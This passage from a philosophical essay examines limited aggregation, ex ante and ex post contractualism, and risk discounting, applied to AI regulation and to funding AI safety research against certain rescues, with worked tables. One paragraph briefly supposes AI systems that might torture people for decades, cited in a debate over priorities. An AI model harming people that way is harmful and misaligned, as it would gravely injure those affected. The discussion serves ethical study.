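| Permanent disability | 200 | No number | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Year of lost work | 20 | No number | No number | 51 | 51 |
| Brief annoyance | 0.001 | No number | No number | No number | 1,000,001 |

The fraction r determines only whether a smaller harm counts, not how much weight it has when it does. Six disabilities outweigh a death whenever disabilities count at all. Because a harm either counts in full or not at all, the rule is very sensitive near the cut-off. In the Delphi panelist's example, a million software engineers are out of work for a year, and their complaints have a total strength of 20 million, as much as 20,000 deaths. If r is 2 percent, a year of lost work just counts, and the regulator should prevent the layoffs even if doing so causes 19,999 deaths.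 If r is 2.1 percent, it no longer counts, and the regulator should let all million lose their jobs to save one person.

Voorhoeve's test gives a fairly clear answer for the disability, which resembles the paraplegia case, and for the annoyance, which no one could put ahead of a stranger's life. The test is much less clear about the year of lost work. Some people would say we must give up a year's income to save a stranger if no one else can, and others that this is too much to ask. Many of the AI harms that governments worry about, such as unemployment and wrongly refused benefits, fall in this middle range.

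Van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, thinks reasonable people can disagree about how much to favor themselves and about whether one harm is relevant to another. An individual who must choose between saving one life and saving a million people from blindness may use her own judgment, and others should accept it. A public institution doesn't have that freedom, because its decision sets or reinforces a rule for everyone, and people need to know that rule in advance. On this view, the test of self-concern can narrow the range of possible cut-offs, but an AI regulator would have to settle on one by some fair procedure.

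Whether a complaint is relevant also depends on the complaint it competes with. With r at 1/20, a year of lost work does not count against a death but does count against a permanent disability, and 11 people each losing a year of work outweigh one disability. This creates problems when the same system does several kinds of harm.

### Balancing instead of summing

*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) points out that the rule is ambiguous when people on the same side face different harms. We could compare each complaint with the strongest one on the opposing side or with the strongest one overall. Philosophers had missed the difference because their examples nearly always put a single kind of harm on each side, which is rarely how real AI failures work.

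Both readings go wrong. In the table, r is 1/20 and the regulator can stop only system A or system B.

| Harm from A | Harm from B | Measured against strongest opposing complaint | Measured against strongest complaint on either side | Steuwer's balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 6 disabilities | Stop B | Stop B | Stop B |
| 1 death, 11 lost years | 6 disabilities, 11 lost years | Stop A | Stop B | Stop B |
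| 61 lost years | 6 disabilities | Stop A | Stop A | Stop A |
| 1 death, 61 lost years | 6 disabilities | Stop A | Stop B | Stop A |

If we measure against the strongest opposing complaint, adding 11 lost years of work to each side reverses the decision. The work lost because of A counts because it is compared with disabilities, while the same loss because of B doesn't count because it is compared with a death. The result is stranger if we measure against the strongest complaint on either side. The regulator should then stop A if it will make 61 people lose a year of work, but should stop B instead on learning that A will also kill someone. This is because the death makes the lost years irrelevant, even though A causes both.

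Steuwer avoids both results by matching complaints against each other instead of comparing totals. The regulator starts with the strongest complaint and balances it against relevant complaints on the other side. Five disabilities balance one death, and ten lost years balance one disability. The regulator then works down to weaker complaints and favors the side that has complaints left unmatched. If system A will kill one person and system B will disable six, five of the disabilities balance the death, and the regulator stops B because of the sixth. When each side has only one kind of harm, as in the four-harm example, balancing therefore gives the same numbers as summing.

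Steuwer adds a veto, which lets a person with a strong complaint block all complaints of a type irrelevant to hers if counting them would prevent her rescue. Joe Horton's objection to balancing without a veto shows why she needs one. Suppose A will kill one person and B will make a thousand people lose a year of work. The regulator should stop A. Now suppose A and B will also disable six people each. Without the veto, five of B's disabilities balance the death, and the sixth balances one of A's. The thousand lost years outweigh A's remaining five disabilities, so the regulator would stop B. The dying person would lose out to harms irrelevant to hers, only because six disabilities were added to each side. With the veto, the regulator ignores the lost years and stops A.

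The veto rests on the argument from respect, that letting someone die to prevent harms irrelevant to hers would trivialize what she stands to lose. She cannot use the veto when it would not save her. If A will kill her and B will disable six people, the six disabilities outweigh her death anyway, so she has no grounds to exclude any lost years that B would also cause.

Steuwer acknowledges that his method also has an odd result: adding the same harm to both sides can reverse the verdict. If A causes one death and 11 lost years, and B causes six disabilities, the regulator should stop A. If A and B each cause one more death, the person B would kill can veto counting the lost years, and the regulator should stop B. Steuwer argues that the new death changes what we can justify to whom. This defense is reasonable, but it makes it harder to treat Tomlin's similar reversals as decisive against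 summing. Mann still defends measuring each complaint against the strongest one on the other side.

Balancing may also not differ much from adding. We can balance one life against another just by pairing people off. But before we can say that five disabilities balance one death, we must have worked out that five are enough, and none of the five could have balanced the death alone. Otsuka's objection to the original tie-breaker, that the complaints prevail only in combination, is stronger here.

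### Losing weight gradually

The jump at 2 percent, from 20,000 deaths' worth of lost work to nothing, would remain under balancing, because Steuwer also treats complaints as either relevant or not. Walen's (2020) proposal in *Risks and weak aggregation* removes the jump. As Mann describes it, a complaint loses moral weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing complaint grows, reaching zero only when the complaint becomes irrelevant. A headache would have some weight against a lost finger, and more against a lost fingertip.

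The idea needs a formula before it can give numbers. One simple choice is to multiply each weaker complaint by

(q − r) / (1 − r)

where q is its strength divided by that of the strongest competing complaint. A complaint equal to its strongest competitor keeps its full weight, and one at the cut-off has none. With r at 1/100, a year of lost work has a q of 1/50 against a death. The formula cuts its strength from 20 to about 0.2, so it takes 4,951 lost years to outweigh the death instead of 51.

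The million unemployed engineers then count for about 202 deaths. As r rises toward 2 percent, that figure falls smoothly to zero, so a small disagreement about the cut-off no longer changes the total from 20,000 deaths to none. However, the regulator must now justify the shape of the slope as well as the point where it ends. The slope also gives less weight to harms that are clearly relevant. With r at 1/100, it takes 27 permanent disabilities to outweigh a death, compared with six under the cut-off.

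*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) mentions a version in which complaints lose weight faster than they lose strength but never become irrelevant. Suppose we multiply each weaker complaint by q. The table compares the three methods by the number of people needed to outweigh one death.

| Harm | Cut-off at 1/100 | Weight falls to zero at 1/100 | Weight never reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
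| Permanent disability | 6 | 27 | 26 |
| Year of lost work | 51 | 4,951 | 2,501 |
| Brief annoyance | No number | No number | Just over a trillion |

Strictly speaking, the version without a cut-off is a form of full aggregation, since enough annoyances would outweigh a death. But one annoyance for each of the world's 8.2 billion people would count for less than 1 percent of a single death, and would not outweigh one permanent disability. A little over 400 million annoyed callers would be enough to outweigh one person's lost year of work.

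## Judging risks before or after the outcome is known

The harms compared so far were all certain to happen unless someone prevented them. Most AI risks are uncertain, and critics of aggregation disagree about how strong a complaint anyone has against a small chance of serious harm.

On the ex ante view, we judge a complaint by a person's prospects before the outcome is known. For a choice between options X and Y,

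ex ante complaint of person i against X = Eᵢ(Y) − Eᵢ(X)

where Eᵢ is person i's expected well-being: how well off i would be in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and summed. If the result is zero or less, i has no complaint. If X only exposes i to a harm of size hᵢ with probability pᵢ, the complaint is pᵢ × hᵢ.

On the ex post view, we judge by the complaints of whoever would end up harmed in each possible outcome. Despite the name, we still decide beforehand, by looking ahead to the people our choice could leave worst off:

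strongest ex post complaint against X = q × h

where h is the harm to the worst-off person, whoever that turns out to be, and q is the probability that anyone at all suffers it. When a billion people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, p is tiny but q is practically 1. Either view can go with non-aggregation or with limited aggregation.

### Three vaccines

The best-known defense of the ex ante view comes from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, restates its main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

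- The paralyzing vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and an independent 0.1 percent chance of dying.
- The selective vaccine leaves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already name because they share a genetic trait.

Rüger puts well-being at 10 for life in full health, 8 for life with a paralyzed leg and 0 for death. Each child's expected well-being is 8 with the paralyzing vaccine and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 with the risky one. A child who dies after the risky vaccine has lost 8 compared with the paralyzing vaccine, which would have kept that child alive with one working leg.

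| Choice | Strongest ex ante complaints | Ex ante verdict | Strongest ex post complaints | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing or risky | 1.99 against paralyzing, none against risky | Risky | 2 against paralyzing, 8 against risky | Paralyzing |
| Paralyzing or selective | 2 against paralyzing, 8 against selective | Paralyzing | 2 against paralyzing, 8 against selective | Paralyzing |
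| Risky or selective | 0.01 against risky, 9.99 against selective | Risky | 10 against each | Tie |

Frick's argument begins with someone who cares only about one child, Ann. That person would give her the risky vaccine, since 9.99 is more than 8. The same is true of every other child, so we can treat the decision as a million separate choices with the same answer. Whatever happens, we can tell each child's family that we did what was in that child's best interest. We could not say this if we had left a million children with a paralyzed leg. The general principle, called ex ante Pareto, is that we should choose an option if it gives everyone better prospects than any alternative.

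Frick also thinks the ex post view overlooks a difference between the risky and selective vaccines. With the risky vaccine, we know only that someone will die, but with the selective vaccine, there are particular children who we know will die. Rüger, who rejects the ex ante view, admits finding the argument from Ann's case very seductive.

### Planes, bridges and other ordinary risks

The ex post view also has a problem with everyday life. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Elizabeth Ashford's example of parts occasionally falling off aircraft and injuring people below. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury. We should expect about ten injuries, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000.

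On the ex post view, which judges a risk by its outcome, air travel is wrong because someone who loses an arm to falling debris has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to give up flying. Driving and using electrical appliances also eventually injure someone. On the ex ante view, which judges a risk before its outcome is known, air travel is permissible because a one-in-a-million risk is a smaller burden than never being able to fly. Ashford concluded that avoiding every remote risk to people who do not benefit would be extremely burdensome.

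Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks the problem extends to almost everything we do. If people knew in advance that a new bridge would kill them, they would hardly agree to it so that others could avoid traffic. Virtually any principle that allows risky activity would put somebody in that position.

But Fried does not recommend the ex ante view as a way out. In Fried's words, it "proves too little" and the ex post view "proves too much." People who do not know how things will turn out for them will want the option with the best expected result. When risks and benefits fall evenly, that option roughly maximizes total well-being, so a contractualist who adopts the ex ante view ends up close to full aggregation.

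The objection to the ex ante view is weaker when risks fall unevenly, as when people who never fly live under flight paths. Fried accepts that such cases exist but considers them exceptional for bodily harm. Fried reads Scanlon as taking the ex post view in 1998. Scanlon has since changed his position, and Rüger notes that he credits an early version of Frick's article.

### Known and unknown victims

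Rüger's case supports Fried's suspicion about the ex ante view. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 made of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. He makes us choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at all the others, where the glass will stop the bullets but splinters will permanently disfigure the 25 hostages. Disfigurement reduces a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5.

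If we can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, she stands to lose 10 and everyone else only 0.5, so on both views we should save her. If the boxes are opaque and no one knows who is in which, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view we should let him kill the person in the ordinary box.

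It is hard to believe that painting the glass could make this permissible. The verdict also depends on the number of hostages. Killing becomes the better choice ex ante once more than 20 people are in heavy-glass boxes, which is exactly when their half-point losses would add up to more than one life. Frick describes the ex ante view as "counting the numbers without aggregating," but when everyone has the same prospects, it gives the same result as aggregating.

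When one person's danger stands out beforehand, the ex ante view makes the opposite mistake and gives numbers too little weight. In a case from the *Summary* of Curran's paper, Bernard will die unless he gets five doses of a medicine. Five other people need one dose each to protect them from the same disease, which exactly one of them will otherwise catch. One person will die whatever we do. On the ex ante view, Bernard's complaint is five times as strong as anyone else's, so we should save him, even though the complaints are equal ex post.

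Many people would accept a preference for Bernard when only one life is at stake on each side. A similar preference is harder to accept for Jones, a trapped miner in an example from Frick. The money for his rescue could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. This would save two lives on average, but Jones has the strongest ex ante complaint, so on the ex ante view we should rescue him. The verdict is the same with 1,000 other miners, where the improvements would save 20 lives on average, and with a million, where they would save 20,000.

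Frick concedes that the ex ante view "goes too far" here, and would add other moral principles, such as concern about a much greater loss of life. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post view could avoid its bad results in the same way. If contractualism has to be supplemented this much, it is unclear what it contributes.

The ex post view gives more sensible answers about the mine. With 100 miners, there is only about a 60 percent chance that leaving the mine as it is would kill two or more people, so Rüger doubts that the ex post view requires us to abandon Jones. With 1,000 miners, two or more deaths are practically certain, and several deaths outweigh one.

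Public health officials face the same conflict between saving the greater number and helping the people most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view matches our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. Francis rejects the most popular versions of both views, objecting that the ex ante view gives known victims too much priority and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons.

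### Discounting the complaints of unknown victims

A defender of the ex post view needs a way to handle harms that are likely but not certain. Counting every possible victim's complaint in full would be absurd. A comment under the *Summary* points out that we then couldn't relieve a horrid migraine if doing so carried a 1 in 100 billion chance of killing a bystander.

Counting only harms that are sure to happen to somebody doesn't work. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) imagines a coin toss that will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. The coin might also land on its edge and harm no one, so it isn't certain that somebody will be harmed, but whether the toss is permissible can hardly depend on that remote possibility.

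The remaining option is to discount by improbability. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, explored how to do this through a series of cases, which Steuwer extends. A comet carrying a deadly germ is heading for the United States. The government can stop the disaster in a way that costs Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, one of his legs. Or it can stop it in a way that gives each of 40 million Californians a 1 in 40 million risk of death. The cases differ in how that risk arises:

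- Dust: a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic trait, and no one knows who that is.
- Wheel: a giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick one Californian at random to die.
- Guns: each Californian has a separate gun aimed at them, with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing.
- Gas: there is a 1 in 40 million chance that a gas turns toxic and kills everyone in California.

In each possible outcome, Steuwer ranks the Californians from worst off to best off and gives each place in the ranking its own complaint:

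ex post complaint at place k = (probability that at least k people die) × (harm of death)

| Case | Risk to each Californian | Probability for the worst off | Probability for the second worst off | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 26% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

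On Frick's ex ante view, Bob has the strongest complaint in every case and keeps his leg. On the discounted ex post view, he should lose it in Dust and Wheel, and probably in Guns too, since a 63 percent chance of death seems worse than a lost leg. But he keeps it in Gas, even though the expected number of deaths is the same, because the risk is correlated and so no Californian has a stronger complaint ex post than ex ante. The risk from an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone or no one is correlated in the same way.

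Steuwer considers this a serious problem. It seems wrong for a death to count for less because many others would die at the same time. The complaints in Gas could match those in Wheel if we added them together, but then it is unclear why we should not also add up the football viewers' complaints in the Transmitter Room. We might reply that even a tiny risk of death is a different kind of complaint from annoyance. But a defender of the ex ante view could say the same about Wheel, and so answer one of the main objections that led people to the ex post view.

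Steuwer proposes discounting complaints for genuine chance but not for ignorance. In Dust, the Californian with the trait is already certain to die, though we don't know who it is. In Wheel, no particular person is certain to die until the ball falls. On this view, we should therefore take Bob's leg in Dust but not in Wheel. The view also protects the hostage in the ordinary glass box, because that person is already inside it.

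Another of Steuwer's examples supports setting aside our ignorance of who will be harmed. A doctor has to give two unconscious patients the same treatment. They have different diseases, and the doctor doesn't know which patient has which. As far as the doctor can tell, both patients have the same prospects. But the doctor knows that any treatment will help one at the other's expense, and should not ignore this.

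This seems right about the doctor. But Otsuka's intuition is that Wheel is as bad as Dust, and many people will share it. The solution also requires genuine chance to exist. Rüger doubts that it does, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on genuine chance.

### Compensating the people who are harmed

Endörfer tries to make the ex post view less restrictive by adding compensation. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris from a plane falls on his field. Suppose $500,000 would leave him no worse off than if the accident had never happened. The airlines could promise this sum to everyone injured by debris, or they could pay 50 cents to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing more to those who are injured. With ten injuries expected, either plan costs about $5 million.

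On the ex post view, the promise of $500,000 removes Jeb's complaint. The strongest complaints then come from people who would have to give up flying, so air travel is permissible. Fifty cents would barely reduce Jeb's complaint.

On the ex ante view, each plan is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so no one can reasonably reject the smaller payment. If the airlines raised that payment to a dollar, everyone would have reason to prefer it, and Jeb would receive a dollar for his arm, which Endörfer calls callous.

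A defender of the ex ante view could say that people have a separate duty to help Jeb. Endörfer replies that if this duty is generous enough to make up for Jeb's loss, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. But if the duty covers only emergency care, leaving Jeb with nothing more is still callous.

A better reply is that most people are risk-averse and would rather have insurance than 50 cents. Endörfer accepts this, but points out that they would still accept a large enough payment in advance, perhaps $10,000 each. This would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million, but if enough people contributed, the burden on each might be small. Risk aversion can therefore explain why 50 cents is too little, but it doesn't entitle Jeb to more if he accepted a better offer before the accident.

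Compensation does not solve every problem for the ex post view. Paying afterward does not make it permissible to shoot at strangers' legs, and those who fund the payments can object if the burden is too great. Above all, money cannot compensate someone who has died.

When deaths are foreseeable, Endörfer would permit an activity only if it prevents a larger number of comparable harms. Ambulances may run red lights if this saves more people than it kills, but not to deliver medicine for a cold. If falling debris would kill Jeb, he thinks perhaps we should not fly over people's homes at all. Compensation thus makes the ex post view easier to accept, but many of the activities Ashford and Fried had in mind, such as driving and construction, also kill people.

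### From small risks of death to many headaches

Small risks also give defenders of full aggregation a new argument. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses them to replace the long chain of lesser and lesser injuries with two premises:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

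Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, describes Norcross's argument that one death is better than five million headaches. The first premise is that one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death. To support it, Norcross imagines a deadly gas that we can direct at one person or spread over five million. Spreading it would kill five people on average, and there is less than a 1 percent chance that no one would die. The second premise is that five million people each facing that risk is better than five million headaches. Here Norcross imagines five million people with headaches who each drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, which seems sensible even if the drive carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. If "better than" is transitive, the conclusion follows from these two premises.

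Critics of aggregation can resist the argument if they read its premises as claims about what we should do. On the ex ante view, the first premise is false when we know who the one person is, because that person's complaint is a million times as strong as anyone else's. On the ex post view, the first premise is plausible but the second is not, at least if we impose the risk ourselves, because someone will almost certainly die for the sake of headache relief. Each reply has a drawback, because it rejects a premise that most people find obvious.

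Dougherty argues that we cannot hold both of two common beliefs about what is permissible. One is that we may not cure many people's headaches instead of saving someone else's life. The other is that we may expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit, as we do when we offer someone a lift to the airport. His argument does not depend on any outcome being better than another.

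In his example, a person has swallowed poison and will get a headache and then die. A reliable antidote is certain to save the person's life but leaves the headache. A chancy antidote will almost certainly cure both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. In shortened form, the argument runs:

1. We may give one person the chancy antidote.
2. If so, we may give it to any number of people, one after another.
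3. If we give it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will be free of their headaches.
4. If we may make a result nearly certain, we may bring it about.
5. Therefore, we may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving someone's life.

Dougherty does not say which belief we should give up, and admits to having found no satisfactory solution.

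Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that the argument trades on an ambiguity about permission. Let Aᵢ stand for giving the chancy antidote to person i, and let P mean "it is permissible that". The second step could then end in either of two ways:

each is permissible: P(A₁) and P(A₂) and … and P(Aₙ)

all together are permissible: P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)

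Each act in a series can be permissible on its own even when doing all of them is not. Someone who has promised to stay home for one evening of the weekend may go out on Saturday or on Sunday, but not on both. Dougherty's conclusion needs permission for the whole series, while the belief about negligible risks supports only permission for each dose taken alone.

Kirkpatrick shows that the two beliefs are consistent, but someone who holds both must still decide when to stop using the chancy antidote, even though the billionth patient has the same odds as the first and the same reason to want it. Derek Parfit thought we should not ignore a very small chance if we take it a very large number of times, which fits the ex post view. A defender of the ex ante view could accept all five steps and give up the belief about headaches whenever no one knows in advance who will die.

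### A formal definition of harm for AI systems

Computer scientists face Norcross's puzzle when they try to define harm precisely enough for an AI system to minimize it. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure the harm a decision causes someone by how far it leaves them below a default level of well-being or the level another decision would have given them, whichever is lower. They argue that simply minimizing total expected harm can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

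One of their examples is a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit or at 80 percent of it. The risk of a fatal crash is one in a million at the limit and half that at the lower speed. They value a quick, safe trip at 1, a slower safe trip at 0.9 and a fatal crash at minus a million. The slower car is better in expectation, by about 0.4, yet most people would still buy the faster one after learning the risks. To match this preference, the definition replaces each probability p with a weight w(p):

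weighted expected harm = w(p₁)h₁ + w(p₂)h₂ + … + w(pₙ)hₙ

If w treats a chance of one in two million as zero, the faster car does less harm.

Beckers and colleagues explain Norcross's puzzle in the same way. Driving is familiar, so people treat a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash as if it were nothing. Poisonous gas is new and frightening, so they give the same risk too much weight. Because they judge the risk differently in each premise, their judgments do not form an inconsistent chain.

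This plausibly explains why people accept both premises, but it doesn't show that they are right to. On average, as many people would die among five million drivers as among five million people exposed to the gas. A manufacturer that adopted its customers' weights would sell cars that kill twice as many of those customers as the slower cars would.

The definition also includes a penalty for unfairness. The designers list groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. These could include every set of five people or fewer. If the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount, the system adds a fixed penalty to the total, so one person's death can count as worse than five million headaches.

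However, the system works out each person's expected harm before it checks for unfairness. An unknown victim has the same expected harm as everyone else, so the penalty doesn't apply. With a large enough penalty and unweighted probabilities, a system that followed this definition would save Zeta if it could see her through the glass, but would let the villain shoot her if the boxes were opaque.

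## Whether small cuts in AI catastrophe risk can outweigh certain rescues

Money spent on AI safety usually slightly reduces a small risk to a great many people. The same money could save a few patients who would otherwise certainly die. Curran asks what critics of aggregation should say about such a choice.

Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients, who have tried everything else and will die without it. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and his donation would halve that risk, to five in ten million. In expectation, 100 people will die without the research and 50 with it:

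expected lives saved = 100,000,000 × (10/10,000,000 − 5/10,000,000) = 50

A defender of full aggregation would tell Arthur to fund the research because it saves 40 more lives in expectation than the treatment. Curran argues that all critics of aggregation should tell him to treat the patients, whether they judge complaints ex ante or ex post, and whether they accept non-aggregation or limited aggregation.

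### The sacrifice test

Ex ante, each patient can object that the research would leave them to die, while each member of the public can object only that the treatment would leave their risk of death five in ten million higher. A patient's complaint is about two million times as strong, so under non-aggregation Arthur should treat the patients.

Under limited aggregation, the public's 100 million complaints would outweigh the patients' ten if the public's complaints were relevant. On the scale used earlier for AI harms, a death has a strength of 1,000 and a brief annoyance has a strength of 0.001. Each of the public's complaints has a strength of 0.0005, half that of a brief annoyance.

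Curran gives two reasons for thinking that such small risks of death are irrelevant when weighed against certain death. One is that the general objections to aggregation apply here too. Ex ante, nobody suffers the sum of 100 million tiny changes in prospects, just as nobody on her driverless train suffers the sum of everyone's lateness. Weighing those changes against ten people's lives also seems not to take seriously what the ten stand to lose.

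Her other reason is the sacrifice test, which she draws from Voorhoeve's account of how far people may favor themselves. A complaint against harm x is relevant to a complaint against harm y only if a person is permitted to refuse to suffer x to save someone else from y.

To apply the test to risk, Curran imagines that Harry sees a child across the road choking on a sweet. Only he can help, but the road has poor visibility, and there is a very small chance that a car will kill him as he crosses. Most people would say that Harry must cross. A tiny risk of death therefore fails the test against a near-certain death, just as a headache does. Curran accepts that intuitions may differ about more abstract versions, such as one where the rescuer must enter a lottery with a small chance of death, but she gives more weight to how people judge everyday risks.

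The risk in Arthur's case, five in ten million, is an everyday one. Francis cites a rate of roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States, so Arthur's case involves about the same risk as five trips. Hardly anyone would think it permissible to let a stranger die to avoid that risk.

### No possible outcome has 50 deaths

The ex post view looks more favorable to AI research. If 50 more people will die without the research, each of them has as strong a complaint as each patient, and there are five times as many of them.

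Curran agrees that this would be right if each person faced an independent risk. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it. But an AI catastrophe is a correlated risk. In her example it kills either all 100 million people or none of them, so it cannot kill just 50 or 100. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result.

Steuwer's ranking of people from worst off to best off shows the difference. The table lists how much the research lowers the probability that the person at each place in the ranking dies.

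| Place in the ranking | Independent risks | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Almost 0 | 1 in 2 million |
| 75th | More than 99% | 1 in 2 million |
| 200th | Almost 0 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100 millionth | Almost 0 | 1 in 2 million |
| Sum over all places | 50 | 50 |

With independent risks, the research does almost nothing for the person in first place, because about 50 people will die even if Arthur funds it. Nearly all of the benefit goes to the people between about 51st and 100th place. With a correlated risk, the same benefit of 50 expected lives saved is spread evenly over 100 million places, so every complaint is as weak ex post as it was ex ante.

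| View | Curran's case (correlated) | Same case with independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, non-aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten |
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | Treat the ten | Treat the ten |
| Ex post, non-aggregation | Treat the ten | Fund the research, if numbers break near-ties |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | Treat the ten | Fund the research |

The last entry in the correlated column needs an argument, since a defender of limited aggregation could still try to add the weak complaints together. Curran replies that Arthur could not justify doing so to the patients. He could tell them that he expects to save 50 other people if the risks are independent, but if they are correlated, he could only say that he has made a very unlikely disaster slightly less likely. The sacrifice test leads to the same conclusion, because no one may leave another person to die in order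 to avoid a further five-in-ten-million chance of dying.

Arthur's expectations cannot be the whole explanation. If there were a 40 percent chance that everyone in the country would die, he would still expect no deaths, in the sense that this is the most likely outcome, but the public's complaints would obviously count. Curran's case depends both on the chance being tiny and on everyone sharing it.

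### High starting risks and a remote island

Curran argues that the starting level of risk makes little difference, even if an AI catastrophe is far likelier than one in a million, as some people think. The strength of a person's complaint depends on how much Arthur can change their risk, and cutting it from 10 percent to 9.99995 percent gives each person the same five-in-ten-million improvement as in her example. She thinks we can seldom do much better than this for people in the distant future, except in cases such as leaving them money in trust. She also allows that a high starting risk might strengthen a complaint somewhat, if we give priority to people whose prospects are poor.

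This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but a high starting risk also leaves more room to reduce it. Somebody might be able to cut a 10 percent risk by one percentage point, which is impossible with a one-in-a-million risk.

Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that we might decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them for probability. The public's complaints would then all count, because one person's death is obviously relevant to another's, and after discounting they would add up to 50 deaths against ten.

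Curran objects that this would forbid almost any risk. Suppose a new flight path would save a great many travelers time but pass over a remote island whose one inhabitant would run a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. If we don't first discount his complaint for the low probability of harm, it is a complaint about death, and the travelers' convenience is irrelevant to it. We could then never open the route, however small the risk. If we discount first, his complaint becomes very weak and the travelers' complaints count.

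### Cash transfers, bed nets and AI research

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, reaches a similar conclusion about Sarah, a donor with $1 million to give away. She can give it to the charity GiveDirectly, which would make a real difference to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for a very small chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Heikkinen prefers the ex ante view and thinks its most plausible versions favor the households. But he doesn't think known beneficiaries should always come first, so he stipulates that giving to the institute is better in expectation, though not overwhelmingly so.

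In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), Marina Moreno compares malaria nets with AI alignment research. She starts from Taurek's position that numbers never count in themselves, and concludes that this position probably favors the near and medium term over the far future.

Rethink Priorities bases its case for malaria nets on three claims. The first is that contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones. The second is that they should likewise prefer large reductions in a few people's risk of grave harm to tiny reductions for any number of people. The third is that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes the nets, reduce some people's risks much more than work on preventing extinction does.

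The second step is the controversial one. The essay supports it with a case in which Amy has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1 percent chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, compared with half a life for helping Amy, but on the ex ante view Amy's complaint probably comes first.

The essay concedes that if the probability of extinction within the lifetimes of people now alive is high enough, and a donor can reduce it by enough, work on AI risk "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism." The writers doubt that most people should be so optimistic about what they can achieve. They mention a common assumption that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one in 10,000, which is still 200 times the reduction in Arthur's case.

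They also discuss AI systems that might torture people for decades. Because this would be far worse than death, a person might have a stronger complaint against a 0.01 percentage point rise in the risk of such torture than someone else has against a 10 percentage point rise in the risk of dying. But they think such outcomes may be extremely improbable, and that it would sound strained to tell a child with no bed net that the money was spent on making such torture slightly less likely.

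Commenters on the essay noticed a problem with the argument for bed nets. Suppose $1 billion would cure Mary, who is otherwise certain to die. At about $3 each, the same money would buy some 330 million nets. If each net cut a person's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, which one commenter considers generous, the nets would save about a million people. Yet on the ex ante view, Mary's complaint is more than 300 times as strong as anyone else's. The reasoning that favors bed nets over AI research therefore also seems to favor curing Mary over buying the nets. Bob Fischer, who wrote the essay with an anonymous collaborator, calls the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker" and prefers to consult several moral theories, including contractualism.

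Curran is also torn. She still thinks a plausible theory should require the bystander to stop the train and should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

### Francis's reply

Francis tries to construct one. In his main case, a hundred Texans are about to die, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million New Yorkers will. We can save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which saves 800 lives in expectation. Defenders of the standard ex ante and ex post views would save the Texans. Francis, who accepts limited aggregation, argues that we should protect New York:

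1. Suppose a lottery will kill 800 New Yorkers out of eight million, and we can either stop it or save one Californian, Ted. We should stop it. So a complaint against a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death is relevant to a complaint against certain death.
2. How strong one person's complaint is, and whether it is relevant, cannot depend on how many other people have the same complaint or on whether we can help them at the same time. So each New Yorker's complaint would still be relevant if he or she were the only person in the lottery.
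3. For the same reason, it is still relevant if the risks are correlated, so that all eight million will die or none will.
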